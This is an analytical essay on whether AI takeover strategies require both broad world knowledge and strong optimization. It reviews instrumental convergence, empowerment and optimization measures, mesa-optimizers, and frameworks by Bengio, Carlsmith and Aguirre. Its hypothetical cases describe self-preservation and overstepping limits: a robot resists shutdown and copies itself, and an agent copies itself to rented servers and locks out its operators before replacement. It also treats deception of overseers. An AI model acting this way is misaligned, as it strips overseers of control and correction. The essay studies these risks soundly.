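# Whether catastrophic AI strategies require both broad world models and strong optimization

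## What the question asks

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about what would lead an AI system to seize resources or deceive the people who oversee it. Some hold that a system would need both broad knowledge of the world and a strong ability to search for the best way to reach its goal. Others think that either one would be enough, or that the danger rises gradually with both. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, illustrated this behavior in a conversation around 1990, reported in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He pointed out that a machine with a narrow goal could adopt a subgoal of enormous scope. A machine meant to play the best possible game of chess, for example, could set out to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. In another version, the machine has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers,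 and takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs.

In these stories, the machine takes resources without being told to, because its goal is to play chess well and more computing power helps. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something further. A student who wants to become a doctor, for example, pursues exam marks instrumentally. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, so a chess machine and a theorem prover might both try to acquire the same computers.

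In one of the pioneering papers on the subject, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot will be dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets people switch it off scores very badly by the robot's own standard. More space, time, matter and free energy would help with almost any project, including chess, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to whoever had those resources before. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he defines a drive as a tendency on which a system will act unless something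 explicitly contradicts it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily and explains it to his friends, while adults at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to object.

The nephew is right that the logic is simple, but it holds only under certain conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated several of them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which gave the thesis its name. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five: staying in existence, keeping its current final goals unchanged, reasoning better, having better technology, and having more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue these things without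 feeling one, just as most people file their tax returns without feeling an urge to do so.

The fact that something would be useful to a system does not show that the system will pursue it, and Bostrom attaches conditions to that inference. The agent's final goal has to extend into the future, since otherwise the agent gains nothing by surviving until tomorrow. The agent has to recognize the instrumental reason, which he thinks is more likely the more intelligent it is. And the resources have to be worth the effort of acquiring them. An agent may do better with what it has if it lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently or if rivals have already taken them.

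On the face of it, a system needs two things to go after extra computers. Its world model (the part of it that predicts how things are and how they would change if it acted) must include computers and some way of getting them, and it must search its options well enough to find that plan and rate it above simply playing the next game. Omohundro's robot implicitly meets both requirements, since a machine that guards its power cord must in some sense have a model of power cords. Whether a training process could instill the same behavior in a system with no such model is disputed.

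Drexler thinks the thesis covers fewer systems than people tend to suppose. His usual example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it is given. Applying more intelligence to the task does not broaden that goal. He argues that for a task with a fixed scope and duration, long-term subgoals such as gathering resources would only waste effort, and that developers can use optimization to suppress both the wasteful actions and the planning behind them.

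Bostrom had considered a case close to this one, in which an agent's final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could keep acquiring resources without limit to recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) will keep checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

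The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Bostrom assumes that extra resources carry no penalty under the agent's goal, and Drexler assumes that waste does. A system with a small goal may therefore still act on a large scale, depending on how much its criterion penalizes further effort. Comparisons of systems by their knowledge and search should also consider a third quantity, goal scope, meaning how far the outcomes that count toward a system's goal extend in space, time and subject matter.

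Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is or how easy it would be to build.

If the thesis is true, we can't infer that a system clever enough to take over the world would be too wise to do it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a reply by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is roughly skill at choosing means to ends, but deny that this skill would be enough to threaten humanity. They argue that a threat on that scale would take a richer general intelligence that includes reflecting on one's own goals, and that a system that reflected in this way might not keep its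 original goal. Bales and colleagues are unconvinced, because history offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without such self-examination. They take more seriously the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. Both of Bostrom's theses could be true of possible goals in general without revealing much about any system a company is likely to build.

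### What makes a strategy catastrophic

A catastrophic strategy is a course of action in which a system gains resources, avoids correction or deceives its overseers as a means to some goal, on a scale that people could not reverse. Instrumental behavior is not harmful in itself. Bales and colleagues describe a theorem-proving system that uses money to hire research assistants or pay for computing infrastructure, as a mathematician with a grant does. Gaining resources becomes catastrophic when the system goes so far that nobody can take them back.

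The words "as a means" exclude accidents from the definition of catastrophic strategies. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians, but the deaths did not advance any goal the cars had. Even a continent-wide blackout would not meet the definition if a faulty controller caused it by accident, but it would if the controller caused it to stop its operators from replacing it.

Misuse also falls outside the question, because a person chooses the means. Someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help is using the model as a tool in their own plan. Bales and colleagues set aside both human error and malicious misuse for this reason, though they add that these risks may be no smaller. They also mention a borderline case, in which someone deliberately gives a system the goal of seeking power. Such a system might do everything Omohundro feared, but its behavior could be explained without instrumental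 convergence.

### Four answers

The disagreement is about necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Wood and a flame are each necessary for a campfire, but neither is sufficient alone, and even together they are not sufficient without air.

The joint-necessity claim is that a catastrophic strategy requires both broad knowledge and strong optimization. It does not imply that a system with both will adopt such a strategy, so a knowledgeable, strongly optimizing system that behaves well for years is not evidence against it. Refuting the claim would require a system that adopts a catastrophic strategy while lacking one of the two. No AI system has yet carried out such a strategy at a scale that people could not reverse, so everyone in the debate has to argue from smaller incidents,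 formal models or imagined cases, and much depends on how well these represent a real catastrophic strategy.

Breadth here means how much of the world a system's predictions cover. Optimization is strong, roughly, when very few of the available options would do as well, by the system's own criterion, as the one it selects. People have given four answers:

- A catastrophic strategy requires both. Without breadth, the search never comes across a plan for taking over computers or fooling an overseer. Without strong optimization, the knowledge is there but nothing singles out such a plan and carries it through.
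- Strong search alone is enough. The actions in question may be few and the system may know little beyond them, but their effects can still spread through the world, and a hard enough search will find the harmful ones if they score well.
- Broad knowledge alone is enough. A system that has absorbed how people scheme and deceive could reproduce that conduct without comparing plans by how well they serve a goal.
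- Risk rises by degrees with both. There is no threshold on either side, and more of one factor can make up for less of the other, much as a hotter flame will light damper wood.

In these answers, "enough" means enough for a system that already has a goal and some reach (the range of outcomes its actions can bring about). The claim is that such a system is still dangerous when the other factor is missing. Drexler rejects both single-factor answers. He argues that strong optimization need not increase risk and can even constrain what a system does, and that a system with broad knowledge can perform a limited task safely. He also denies that the combination is dangerous in itself, provided that the tasks stay bounded.

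### Four familiar systems

A system can have a broad world model, strong optimization, both, or neither, and a well-known kind of system seems to fit each combination. One of the four involves reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a system's behavior and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more frequent.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
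| Narrow knowledge | A thermostat, which measures one temperature and switches a heater on or off | A chess engine, which compares vast numbers of move sequences, all of them on the board |
| Broad knowledge | A language model whose only training is to predict text, which picks up facts about people, institutions and machines from their writings | A language-model agent with reinforcement learning on top, which has similar knowledge and acts through software tools to complete tasks |

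If a catastrophic strategy requires both factors, only the agent in the lower-right cell could adopt one. If strong search is enough, the chess engine's cell is also dangerous, and if broad knowledge is enough, so is the text predictor's. If risk rises by degrees, the lower-right cell is the most dangerous, but the boundaries between cells don't mark sharp changes in risk.

Drexler (2018) used similar cases in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded his report of the same name. He called AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go. The case that worried him was a reinforcement learner with the goal of making as much money as possible, free to read and write anywhere on the internet, with no checks. Between these he put an imaginary translator that uses complete knowledge of the world and of human beings to turn one string of characters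 into another. The translator fits the table poorly. Its knowledge is as broad as possible, and superhumanly good translation presumably takes strong optimization of some sort, but only the translated text counts toward its goal.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, calls Omohundro's worry about such drives misguided, and for the chess programs that people actually run it is hard to disagree. Such a program compares only legal moves. A faster computer lets it compare longer sequences of them, but no sequence of legal moves includes buying hardware or disabling a power switch. The example does not rule out danger from a strong search over some other small set of actions that affect more of the world than chess moves do.

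The placements in the table are provisional, and later sections test them. A thermostat picks the better of its two options nearly every time, so on some definitions it would be an excellent optimizer. The text predictor comes from a training process that optimizes very strongly, and researchers disagree about whether that is evidence about how the finished model selects its outputs. The agent's cell includes both models trained with a little reinforcement learning and models trained with a great deal.

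## What counts as breadth and what counts as strong optimization

The all-knowing translator was hard to place in the table because its knowledge is wide and its goal scope is narrow. "Breadth" can refer to knowledge, goal scope, or reach, and any one of these can be wide while the other two are narrow.

Two good examples come from comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. One reader imagines a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with a power source and all kinds of sensors but no internet connection, robot arm or contact with people. It could learn almost anything but couldn't use that knowledge to change the world. If its goal is to predict tomorrow's temperature in Oslo, its knowledge is broad but its goal and influence are narrow. Another reader imagines that the village idiot learns the password to an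 enormous abandoned bank account. He knows one more fact than before, and he may want only a better lunch, but he can now bring about outcomes that Einstein couldn't.

Goal scope can also be wide by itself. Imagine a program that is scored on the average temperature of the Earth over the next thousand years, but has only one thermometer and can only switch one lamp on or off. Its goal covers the whole planet, but it can barely affect its score.

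In reinforcement learning, the standard measure of the time dimension of goal scope is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers multiply a reward that arrives i steps from now by γ to the power i. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, work through an example with γ = 0.95, where a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. They put the agent's effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps here, and note that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent with a horizon of 20 steps has almost no reason to acquire computers that will only become useful at step 500, however much it knows about computers.

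Breadth of knowledge is harder to quantify. Legg and Hutter question an old definition of intelligence as knowledge possessed, since it might make a library intelligent. They say the knowledge must be usable for some purpose. A library also has no world model, because it does not predict the effects of actions.

### Reach as a number of bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of reach in 2005 and called it "empowerment". Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate it in *Empowerment* (2013) by asking whether owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because the corkscrew gives them an option they would otherwise lack.

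Suppose that an agent takes an action A and the world ends up in a state S. The mutual information between the two, written I(A; S), is the amount by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state. Empowerment is the highest value that this quantity could take under any way of choosing actions:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the agent's actions

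Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an agent has eight buttons that each always lead to a different state, and it presses them equally often, the result is as uncertain as three coin tosses. Knowing which button it pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so its empowerment is 3 bits. If four of the buttons instead lead to one state and the other four to another, the agent still has eight actions but can reach only two states, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

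Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure in a maze, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions. In an open area these lead to only 61 squares, or about 5.9 bits, because many sequences end in the same place. From the closed end of a long, narrow corridor, the same agent can reach only six squares, or about 2.6 bits.

Empowerment doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. Eight buttons that each light up a different digit on a display give 3 bits, while a single switch that cuts the power to a city gives 1 bit, so a low value does not make a system safe. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

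Klyubin and colleagues' measure is also limited to effects that the agent can later sense. On this measure, someone who posts a letter that starts a war, but never hears about the war, has no influence over it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a formula with a separate term that selects which parts of the future state count, so an analyst can include everything and measure influence over the whole state. That version fits the idea of reach better, since a system can do irreversible damage without noticing.

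Empowerment also helps to separate reach from knowledge. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could actually have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A system on a badly secured network may be able to reach the company's payroll without knowing it exists.

Knowledge can also let an agent control outcomes that it could otherwise only affect. Suppose that two buttons light two lamps, and a hidden switch swaps the wiring half the time. An agent that can't tell how the switch is set has 0 bits of control over which lamp lights, because either button is equally likely to light either lamp. An agent that can see the switch has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment with knowledge of the world's state is at least as high as empowerment without it. This gives some support to the knowledge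 half of the joint-necessity claim, but only for deliberate control, since someone pressing buttons at random will still light lamps.

### A system that can only write

A system that can only produce text seems to have very little reach. At each step it adds one symbol from a fixed list. If the list has 64 symbols, each step carries at most 6 bits, and a 200-symbol message carries at most 1,200 bits.

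That figure is an upper limit on the system's reach, and the readers determine how much of that reach the system gets. If nobody opens the message, the system has no influence beyond the file. If a clerk uses the message only to approve or refuse a loan, the system can bring about two outcomes, which is 1 bit. If a programmer pastes whatever the system writes into a company's main server, the system can do roughly whatever that server can do. The system and its list of symbols are the same in all three cases. Salge and colleagues define empowerment separately for each state of the world, and the state here includes who is reading and what they are able and willing to do.

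Conversation can add more reach, because the system sees the replies. The simplest version of empowerment assumes the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, but Salge and colleagues report an example in which letting the agent react increases its empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person working alongside a robot and lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. A model of a persuasive chatbot would need the same feature.

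Two advisers with the same readers can still differ in the scope of their goals. Drexler distinguishes a system that optimizes its advice for the results it produces from one that optimizes for the results the advice would produce if the client acted on it. The first gains by manipulating the client, because even good advice produces no results if the client ignores it. The second ranks options only by what would happen if the client chose them, so its score doesn't depend on whether the client does. Drexler adds that competition may still favor systems whose messages are perversely appealing. We therefore learn very little about a text-only system's reach or goal from hearing it called narrow.

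### Optimization strength in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* itself, Yudkowsky proposes a way to say how strongly a process has steered toward what it prefers. Rank the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and take the logarithm:

Bits of optimization = log₂ (1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely options counts as 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10. Picking the second best is 9 bits, and picking one that barely makes the top 32 is 5. Each additional bit halves the number of options at least as good as the one picked. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. In Yudkowsky's example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

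This calculation assumes that the options are equally likely. If a random choice would land on the best option half of the time, choosing it counts as 1 bit of optimization, even if there are 1,023 alternatives. The measure therefore needs a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if nothing were optimizing, and people can disagree about what that should be.

The measured strength of optimization also depends on how the options are divided up. A thermostat that makes the better of two choices gets at most 1 bit each time, which seems about right. But if it chooses once a minute and a whole day of choices counts as a single option, there are 2 to the power 1,440 options, and a thermostat that hits the single best one gets 1,440 bits. A person who finds the best of a million business plans gets only about 20 bits. Comparing two systems only makes sense if the options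 are counted in the same way for both.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several such measures, gives a neater version of the problem. Someone faces two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first button takes no more effort than pressing the second. It counts as an enormous amount of optimization when measured against all possible worlds, but only 1 bit when measured against the two available options.

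The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should count for more if the second outcome is almost as good as the first than if it is barely better than the third, but the ranking is the same in both cases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. But utilities, like temperatures, have no natural zero or unit. One proposed fix sets the zero at the worst outcome, so adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score as low as one likes. Another, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, doubles the score when all the utilities are doubled, though this doesn't change the agent's preferences. The review ends without a measure that its writers find satisfactory.

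Counting bits also ignores how much work a process does to find its result. A process that finds the best of 1,024 options by luck on its first attempt gets the same 10 bits as one that tries them all. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post compares two tasks of writing out 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the bits have to form a music file of a good song. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that a system limited to trying random strings would find it harder than the second. He seems to be right about that system, but he thereby concedes that bits don't measure how hard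 a real system has to search.

For catastrophic strategies, the most important omission from Yudkowsky's measure is side effects. Another commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads the next time somebody flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its energy) to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked and the coin still exists. By Yudkowsky's measure, it has exerted roughly 1 bit of optimization, because the outcome it wanted already had a probability of about one half.

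The answer changes if one counts plans instead of outcomes, which Yudkowsky's post also allows. Hardly any of the plans open to the AI would make it as certain about the coin as the Dyson sphere does, so by that count it has optimized extremely strongly. Counting plans also resolves the case of the village idiot. When one counts outcomes, his bank account gives him more optimization power than Einstein, although he searches no harder than before, so counting outcomes mixes reach with search. If one instead asks how few of the plans open to him would serve his purposes as well as the one he picks, he scores low unless he spends the money cleverly. The joint-necessity claim needs optimization strength in this second sense, measured over plans. One can rarely calculate this exactly for a real system, as Yudkowsky concedes about his own measure.

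### Search in training and search by the system itself

Neither way of counting shows where the selection took place. Developers build a neural network by choosing an objective and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters until it scores well. This process is a powerful search, but the finished network does not have to do any searching itself.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm, because the designer did the searching by going through possible objects until one worked. By this definition an ordinary image classifier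 is not an optimizer either, although training optimized it heavily.

Sometimes, though, a network scores best in training by learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and a network that itself searches a mesa-optimizer. They compare the learning algorithm to evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out behaviors that selection has already found. Humans also plan, which has allowed them to do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

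A network's own objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might go to the red objects just as skillfully. The objective it learned determines where it goes, even if its developers chose a different one.

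Bits of optimization cannot distinguish the two kinds of system, because they depend only on results. In a reply under his post, Yudkowsky calls a program that plays perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, and considers it irrelevant that the program is deterministic. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the program is an optimizer if it compares moves as it plays but not if it reads them off a stored table, even though it could make the same moves either way.

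Whether "strong optimization" includes training or means only search by the running system changes what counts as evidence about the claim that catastrophic strategies require both broad world models and strong optimization. Suppose a language model trained only to predict text adopts a catastrophic strategy. If training counts, the model has both broad knowledge and strong optimization, so its strategy would not show that broad knowledge is enough by itself. If only search by the running system counts, and the model does little of it, the strategy would refute the claim.

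The same applies when a system misleads an observer without a plan or a model of the observer, because selection rewarded the deception. Suppose a model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right, because human graders prefer confident answers. Strong optimization produced this behavior, but all of that optimization could have happened during training. Someone who thinks such behavior could add up to a catastrophe would say that run-time search is unnecessary. A defender of the claim can reply that the model is not deceiving anyone as a means to a goal of its own, or that training was the optimizer. The second reply makes the claim much weaker, because nearly every modern AI system is heavily optimized in training and the condition would exclude almost none of them.

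Drexler likewise means optimization by the developers when he says that strong optimization can make a system safer, so he could be right even if a system that itself searches hard through plans is dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that push consistently toward an unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search gives a system enough structure to do this. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behavior. A system might conceivably behave this way through many learned habits that happen to favor the same objective.

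### Definitions of intelligence that combine the two

Many arguments about AI risk refer to "intelligence" and mention neither knowledge nor search. Some of the best-known definitions of the word combine breadth with optimization. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". "Achieve goals" is about how well the agent selects its actions, and "wide range" is about breadth. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π adds up its performance over every environment μ in the set E of computable environments:

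Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all μ in E

Here V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit shortest program has a weight of about one in a million.

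An agent can raise its total by doing better in environments it already handles or by handling new ones. If two environments are equally complex, a specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second gets the same total from them as a generalist that scores 0.5 in both. Over all environments a pure specialist will usually do badly, which is what Legg and Hutter want. They point out that a change in the rules of chess would have made IBM's chess computer Deep Blue useless without human help, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. But the total is a single number, so we can't tell from it how much is due to breadth and how much to skill.

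Even the preference for generalists depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealized computer used to define the length of the shortest program. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one can pick a reference machine on which an agent's intelligence comes as close as one likes to its score in any single environment. A chess specialist could then rank near the top on a machine that gives chess nearly all of the weight. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which presents an earlier version of the measure, fixes one machine. This makes the numbers consistent but doesn't show that the machine was the right one. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that nobody can calculate the exact value in any case, because no algorithm can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment.

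Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures optimization in bits, "cross-domain" adds breadth, and "efficient" accounts for the resources used, which the bits leave out. In a reply under his post, he says that he does not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain, so he keeps optimization and breadth distinct even though his definition combines them. The phrase "optimization power" can refer either to the measure in bits or to a measure that includes breadth. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses it for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which includes breadth.

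Other definitions leave breadth out. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. A chess engine has a lot of this power. Under their definition, the claim that a catastrophic strategy requires intelligence leaves open the possibility that strong search over chess moves is enough. Under Yudkowsky's, it is much closer to the joint-necessity claim.

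Bostrom's condition that an agent must recognize its instrumental reasons has the same ambiguity. An agent could fail to meet it because its world model doesn't include the relevant means, or because it searches too weakly to find them among everything it knows.

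## The argument that both are needed

A system that recognizes an instrumental reason, as Bostrom's condition demands, may still not act on it. It must also be able to carry out the strategy, and it must prefer the strategy to the ordinary way of doing its job. One can reconstruct the case for the joint-necessity claim from these requirements. A system adopts a catastrophic strategy as a means to its goal only if:

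1. its world model represents the strategy, including the people, machines and institutions that the strategy depends on (the knowledge premise);
2. some sequence of actions open to the system would carry the strategy out (the reach premise);
3. its search finds the strategy and selects it over the ordinary options (the optimization premise); and
4. the strategy serves its goal better than the ordinary options do, even allowing for the costs and risks (the goal-scope premise).

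If an AI agent runs a company's web servers and its operators plan to replace it next month, it could copy itself to rented machines elsewhere and lock the operators out. It can't come up with this plan if its world model covers only the load and temperature of the servers. If it understands operators and rented machines but can only restart servers, it can't carry the plan out. If it repeats whatever fixed the last similar problem, it never compares the plan with anything else. And if its goal is to keep the website running tonight, being replaced next month doesn't affect that goal.

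The premises don't yet show that the knowledge must be broad or the optimization strong, as the joint-necessity claim says. To show that the knowledge must be broad, a defender has to add that any strategy people can't reverse must deal with people who would try to reverse it, so the system must know a good deal about them. To show that the optimization must be strong, the defender has to add that such strategies are rare among the plans open to the system. If one plan in a million is a takeover plan that beats all the ordinary ones, selecting one takes about 20 bits of optimization, but if one in eight is, it takes only 3 bits, and a fairly weak search would do. The argument also doesn't cover harmful steps that training has instilled without the system ever representing where they lead.

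### Three published versions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) claims that an AI system must have affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence to pose the dangers the paper describes, chiefly that people lose control of it. Affordances are the range of actions open to the system, and correspond to reach. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralyzed, has no affordances in this sense, however intelligent the person is. Goal-directedness includes the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. Intelligence covers both knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

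Because knowledge and reasoning both fall under intelligence, the three-property claim does not show that a dangerous system needs a lot of both. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a kind of reasoning and describe it as an optimization problem. They say that reasoning is necessary for using knowledge effectively, but only that knowledge "helps" in making good plans. They add that an agent doesn't need to find the best plan, since several will be good enough. If some of those plans are catastrophic, a system may not need very strong optimization to find one.

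Goal-directedness doesn't fill the gap, because the argument uses a broad definition of it. Under this definition, a classifier has a preference if its builders artificially give one class twice as much weight as another. A cancer detector whose builders gave tumors this extra weight, so that it would miss fewer of them, would therefore be goal-directed, even though extra computers would be of no use to it.

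Bengio and colleagues' remarks on narrow systems support the knowledge premise more directly. Some existing systems already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess or detecting cancer in medical images, but they think such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. If developers chose a narrow AI's domain to exclude expertise in areas like persuasion and hacking, the group would expect it to be unable to escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its specialty. Persuasion and hacking are also ways of getting people and other machines to act, so a system that learns them gains more ability to affect the world as well as more knowledge.

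Bengio and colleagues sometimes make a weaker claim than strict necessity. They treat each property as a matter of degree and conclude that removing any one of them would mitigate "most" categories of loss-of-control risk. For narrow agents, they say some risk remains but may be small enough for people to run the systems safely. The claim that danger is much less likely unless a system has all three properties is easier to defend than the claim that it is impossible.

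The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the conditions more finely in the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He says an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended, and he lists three groups of prerequisites for the standard cases.

The agency prerequisites include both search and knowledge. The AI has to be able to search over plans and choose among them by some criterion, and this planning has to drive its behavior. A language model might, for example, write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. The AI also has to stick to its plan long enough to complete it. The plans it considers have to include a rogue one, so it needs a world model good enough to work out how it could gain power and what it could use that power for.

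An AI might fail to consider a rogue plan because it would reject the plan anyway, or because its search is weak or its knowledge patchy. Carlsmith finds the second reason less reassuring. Most employees have never thought about embezzling from their company and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbor, even though the robbery would suit him very well, but the neighbor is safe only until the sociopath thinks of it. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on this kind of protection when the agent is superintelligent.

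To meet the motivation prerequisites, the AI has to care at least a little about causing certain outcomes, and its concern has to extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if doing so would help.

The incentive prerequisites require going rogue to be the AI's better choice overall. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, using the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to flee abroad and live under another name. If she fails, she may go to prison.

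Carlsmith puts no numbers on the employee's preferences, but invented ones show how the comparison works. Suppose she rates staying in her job at 60 out of 100 and failed theft at 10. She rates life on the run with the money at 90, but subtracts 20 because she hates lying and stealing, which leaves 70. At even odds of success, theft is worth 40 to her (half of 70 plus half of 10), so she stays in her job. She would steal only if she thought her chance of success was above five in six. If she had no qualms about lying and stealing, she would steal at any chance above five in eight.

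The employee's knowledge and planning skill are the same in both cases, but her decision can differ. According to Carlsmith, it depends on her satisfaction with the honest option, her ambition for what success would bring, her inhibition about what she would have to do on the way, and her aversion to failure. Better planning could push her either way, because she would find safer ways to steal but also better ways to earn money honestly. The case therefore supports the goal-scope premise, but "scope" is too narrow a word for it, because a system could care about the distant future and still prefer its ordinary options.

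Carlsmith limits his list to the "paradigm" cases, so he leaves open that an AI could seek power without meeting every condition on the list. He mentions that an AI might come to value power for its own sake, perhaps because power was useful during training, which reinforced seeking it. Explaining this behavior would take a more specific account of how AI systems acquire their motives.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He takes AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", to mean "autonomous general intelligence". In March 2025, he wrote that only humans combined all three properties to a high degree.

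He cares about generality partly because people can't say in advance what kinds of things a general system will do. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but everyone knows it will only play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it picked up abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. This concern differs from the knowledge premise, which is about whether the system can conceive of the harmful plan, but both imply that narrow systems are easier to trust.

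In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he sorts systems by how many of the properties they have. The least worrying have only one, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two have wider uses but carry more risk and take much more effort to manage. He warns most strongly about systems that combine all three, and asks for great care with those that come close.

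Aguirre's claim is therefore one of degree. He says a system with two of the three properties is less safe than a system with one, so he doesn't treat the overlap of all three as strictly necessary for any danger. This doesn't refute the joint-necessity claim, because he is counting more kinds of harm. The risks he lists for systems without all three properties include criminals getting expert help with chemical weapons, scams by machines that impersonate people, lost jobs, and addictive content. In most of these, a person or a company chooses the means, so they are not catastrophic strategies of the system's own. Still, his request for care near the overlap suggests that he expects loss of control to become gradually more likely as systems approach it.

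The three versions divide up the same ground in different ways:

| What the strategy needs | Bengio and colleagues | Carlsmith | Aguirre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge to represent it | Knowledge, as part of intelligence | A world model that reveals paths to power and the uses of power | Generality, in part |
| Reach to carry it out | Affordances | The AI's options and their chances of success | Autonomy, in part |
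| Optimization to select it | Reasoning, as part of intelligence | Planning that drives behavior | Intelligence |
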